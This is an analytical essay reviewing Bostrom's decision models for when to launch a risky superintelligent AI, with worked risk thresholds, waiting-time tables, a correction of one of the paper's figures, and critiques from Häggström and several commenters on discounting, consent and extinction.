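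A patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom's second model gives people a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch (one in 40) and lets safety work reduce the risk of the launch by a fixed proportion each year. Working through the trade-off gives the level of risk at which to launch:

highest acceptable risk = (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *g*)

Here *m* is the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* is the rate after it and *g* is the rate of safety progress. The formula is the same as Binder's limit, except that ordinary death replaces doom and there is a small deduction, *n*, because people also enjoy the years they spend waiting. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the developer should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

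The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for a range of starting risks, with one correction.

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
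| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

For a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress, the paper gives a wait of 14.3 years, the same figure it gives for a starting risk of 80%. A commenter who rebuilt the model reported that the wait should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result. At that rate of progress, the developer should launch when the risk reaches 69%, and it takes 31.4 years to fall that far from 95%.

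A long shot with a 5% chance of success falls in the table's 95% risk column. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favor launching immediately even at that risk. In this table, they do so only when safety work is making no progress. If it makes even 0.1% progress a year, the best choice is to wait nearly 17 years.

The waits in that column are longest when progress is slow. When progress is fast, the launch is soon safe enough, and when there is almost none, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

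The recommended delay depends on the risk, so if it is three years today, it won't still be three years next year, when the risk will have fallen. This answers one reader's suspicion that the launch date would never arrive because the average person would still have 40 years left next year.

The same formula can include the risk that rivals cause doom. If that risk is 10% a year, on top of the 2.5% death rate, and safety progress is 10% a year, the acceptable launch risk rises to about 54%. The wait from a starting risk of 95% then falls from 15.5 years to 5.4, compared with a little over six years when only humanity's survival counts. If doom is expected in about two years, counting ordinary deaths barely changes the best launch date, because few people would die of other causes in so short a time. Both methods give a wait of about 1.3 years. If success brought only ordinary lifespans, the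 wait with a 10% yearly risk of doom would be 7.4 years, because a failed launch would destroy a larger share of what people had to gain.

### Is the thousandth year worth as much as the next one?

In Bostrom's first models, a year of life in the 30th century is worth as much as next year. If future years are instead discounted at 3% a year, and death rates are constant, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch from 97% to 44%.

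The best wait also gets longer. With a starting risk of 95% and 1% safety progress, it is 93 years instead of 31. If life after success is also twice as good, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching rises back to 72%, and the best wait falls to 44 years.

People may also value each extra year less the more years they already have. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. He uses a curve from health economics under which the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the toss would be worth taking only if the chance of heads were at least 60%. With this adjustment alone, 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as 40 rather than 35 times,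 and the 97% limit falls to 93%.

Bostrom then combines the curve with 3% discounting and a doubling in quality of life. The results below are for a launch that starts with a 5% chance of success.

| Yearly safety progress | Best wait | Chance of success at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | Never launch | – |
| 0.1% | 294 years | 29% |
| 1% | 46 years | 40% |
| 10% | 14 years | 78% |
| 50% | 4.5 years | 96% |

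The developer never launches in these cases while the chance of success is still 5%. Bostrom's paper has a reputation for allowing enormous risks, and its simplest model does allow them, but the model used here is a poor guide for anyone who wants to launch a long shot now. It leaves out the pessimist's main reason to hurry, that somebody else may soon cause doom.

### Pausing with the finished AI

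Bostrom's later models include the burst of safety progress that he expects once researchers have a finished system to study. In his main example, the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

If such a system existed today with a 50% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, just long enough to get the fastest gains. With a 95% risk, it would be 6.3 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 38%, raising the launch's chance of success from 5% to about 62%.

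He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose building the system would normally take ten years and risk falls 5% a year. If the starting risk is 50%, the developer would ideally skip those ten years and spend 1.3 years testing the finished system. If the starting risk is 95%, the best launch date is the ten-year mark, when the system would have been ready anyway. Hurrying to launch therefore helps people who are moderately worried more than people who are nearly certain of doom.

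A single developer may not be able to pause for long. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on safety work, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, far short of 6.3 years. Longer pauses would need governments or rivals to cooperate, and he worries that such pauses could push the work into secret programmes or become permanent bans.

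His last model adds safety tests. The developer starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers that average to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

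Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, but it doesn't always make the launch safer. In the main example, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario where the five-year stage of safety work goes twice as fast, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because systems that pass can launch sooner.

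If progress against ageing came by other means, fewer people would die during the wait. If death rates fell to the level of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, the best pause for a system with a 95% risk would rise from 6.3 years to almost 25. One reader complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is. In the discussion below the paper, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine, or cryonics (preserving the dead at low temperature for later revival), would be a good reason to launch later. He added that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics.

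### Why the 97% limit doesn't justify a long shot

A pessimist might cite Bostrom's figure to argue that even a 97% risk of killing everyone is acceptable. A pessimist's assumptions seem to raise the limit further in Bostrom's simplest model. If doom is certain in ten years and success brings 1,400 years of life, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 99.3%.

But the 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and even in Bostrom's models, a developer who can wait for better odds usually should. The comparison also leaves out any chance that someone else ends the danger. If doom were ten years away and waiting gave a 5% chance of the same long lives, a launch would need a 5.7% chance of success to break even, rather than 0.7%.

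The figure also leaves out everyone who might live later. Suppose an international halt would give humanity a 90% chance of survival with ordinary lifespans, and doom would come in ten years if the halt failed. People now alive could then expect 37 more years on average. A launch with a 3% chance of bringing 1,400 years would give them an average of 42, so a developer who counted only their years would launch, even though this would cut humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 3%.

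A launch can raise the life expectancy of everyone alive while nearly eliminating humanity's chance of a future, so the limit can't replace the comparison between *q* and *s*. Bostrom acknowledges that extinction matters much more on an impersonal view. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in the new paper but left it for later work, which he says may never appear.

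Finally, the limit assumes that success brings very long lives, which a pivotal act might not do. An AI that only destroyed the world's GPUs would leave people to age as before, and might delay medicine that could help them. *L* would then be about 40 years, and with doom ten years away, the launch's chance of success would need to exceed the chance of survival by default by about 25 percentage points. To argue that a small margin is enough, the developer must expect the AI to be safe enough to run medical research for the whole world, which is a stronger claim than that it can stop other developers.

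### Who agreed to the operation?

People would want the launch at different times. In the simplest model, someone with five years left to live should accept a launch with a 0.4% chance of success, while someone with 70 years left should insist on 5%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks giving priority to the worse off would make the best launch date earlier.

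A critic could object that extending the life of a 70-year-old matters less than protecting the young, because the 70-year-old has already had a full life. Bostrom suspects that this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their last year of life for excellent health. This is evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would risk everyone else's life for a chance to live for centuries.

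Häggström guesses that most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He also accuses Bostrom of ignoring concern for future generations and of never mentioning consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, and Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches the AI.

In his earlier paper, he explains why he doesn't ask for unanimity. Giving everyone a veto would block any project that affected many people, though without one, some people will bear a risk they refused. He settles for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Such consent would be especially hard to get for a secret or hurried launch, since a developer couldn't put a plan to disable its rivals to a vote without warning them.

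Häggström also discusses how much extinction risk people should tolerate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. Häggström thinks the present risk is well into double digits and far above anything he would accept. He warns against applying a limit meant for AI as a whole to each new model separately. If developers took a 2% risk on each of 35 releases, extinction would be slightly more likely than not. A launch that stopped all other developers would carry the risk only once, but one that merely bought time might have to be repeated.

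In the online discussion, Bostrom answered similar objections from readers. He said he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his own all-things-considered view, but that it could be part of a more plausible position and was worth studying separately. On consent, he replied that one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

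One critic replied that caring less about future people isn't the same as being indifferent to extinction. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end, politicians would call it a catastrophe, yet it would count as no loss in Bostrom's model. Another reader took Bostrom's side and cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people who were simply asked about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. The evidence on what people want is mixed, but Bostrom's calculations give humanity's survival no weight of its own, and adding even a modest weight changes the results.

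The commenter who found the error in the table tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, while life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008. Every launch in the original table comes at least four years later, or at least 28 years later if people would give up half their life expectancy.

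### Killing 97% of people

The same commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. If so, the simplest model gives the same score to two different plans. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving each person 1,400 years. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years.

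Most people would find the second plan monstrous. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves hundreds of millions of people who could rebuild. The first plan must therefore be monstrous too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people care about the unequal result. The commenter answered that the same comparison is also an objection to Bostrom's later models, at lower risks. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and 5% safety progress, launching is optimal in the timing model while the risk is still 32%.

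Bostrom is right that some of the horror at the second plan comes from the deliberate killing, and that horror may not carry over to a launch. A launch also gives everyone the same chance. But neither reply explains why a model for choosing when to risk extinction should treat the death of everyone the same as the death of almost everyone. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, that is the most important difference between the two plans.

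### Does success bring money or years?

Economists have studied a related trade-off between faster growth and a risk of extinction. Bostrom's summary of this work includes Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner accepts a much higher total risk.

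An invented example shows why. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points, and a launch would make everyone richer without changing how long they live. If every tenfold rise in income adds 2.3 points, a launch that made people ten times richer would justify a risk of up to 28% of killing everyone, and one that made them a thousand times richer would justify up to 54%. But if people run out of useful things to buy, so that no amount of money can add more than 1 point, the highest acceptable risk is 14%.

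Suppose the launch also raises life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Even if money can add only 1 point a year, the acceptable risk rises from 14% to about 98%. Without the extra money, it is 97%, which is Bostrom's figure. Nearly all of his tolerance for risk therefore comes from the extra years rather than the wealth.

Bostrom also cites earlier work by Jones and Robert Hall on health spending. As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them but an extra year of life matters just as much, so they spend more of their income on staying alive. In a later paper, Jones argued that the same reasoning can justify slowing growth to make life safer. An AI that brings only wealth is therefore less useful to people who are already rich, and they place a higher value on the lives it puts at risk.

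Jones's yearly risk also differs from the single risk of a launch. A 1% yearly risk adds up to 33% over 40 years, but the planner can switch the AI off before then and keep the growth it has already produced. A developer who launches an AI powerful enough to stop everybody else may be unable to switch it off, and takes the whole risk on the first day.
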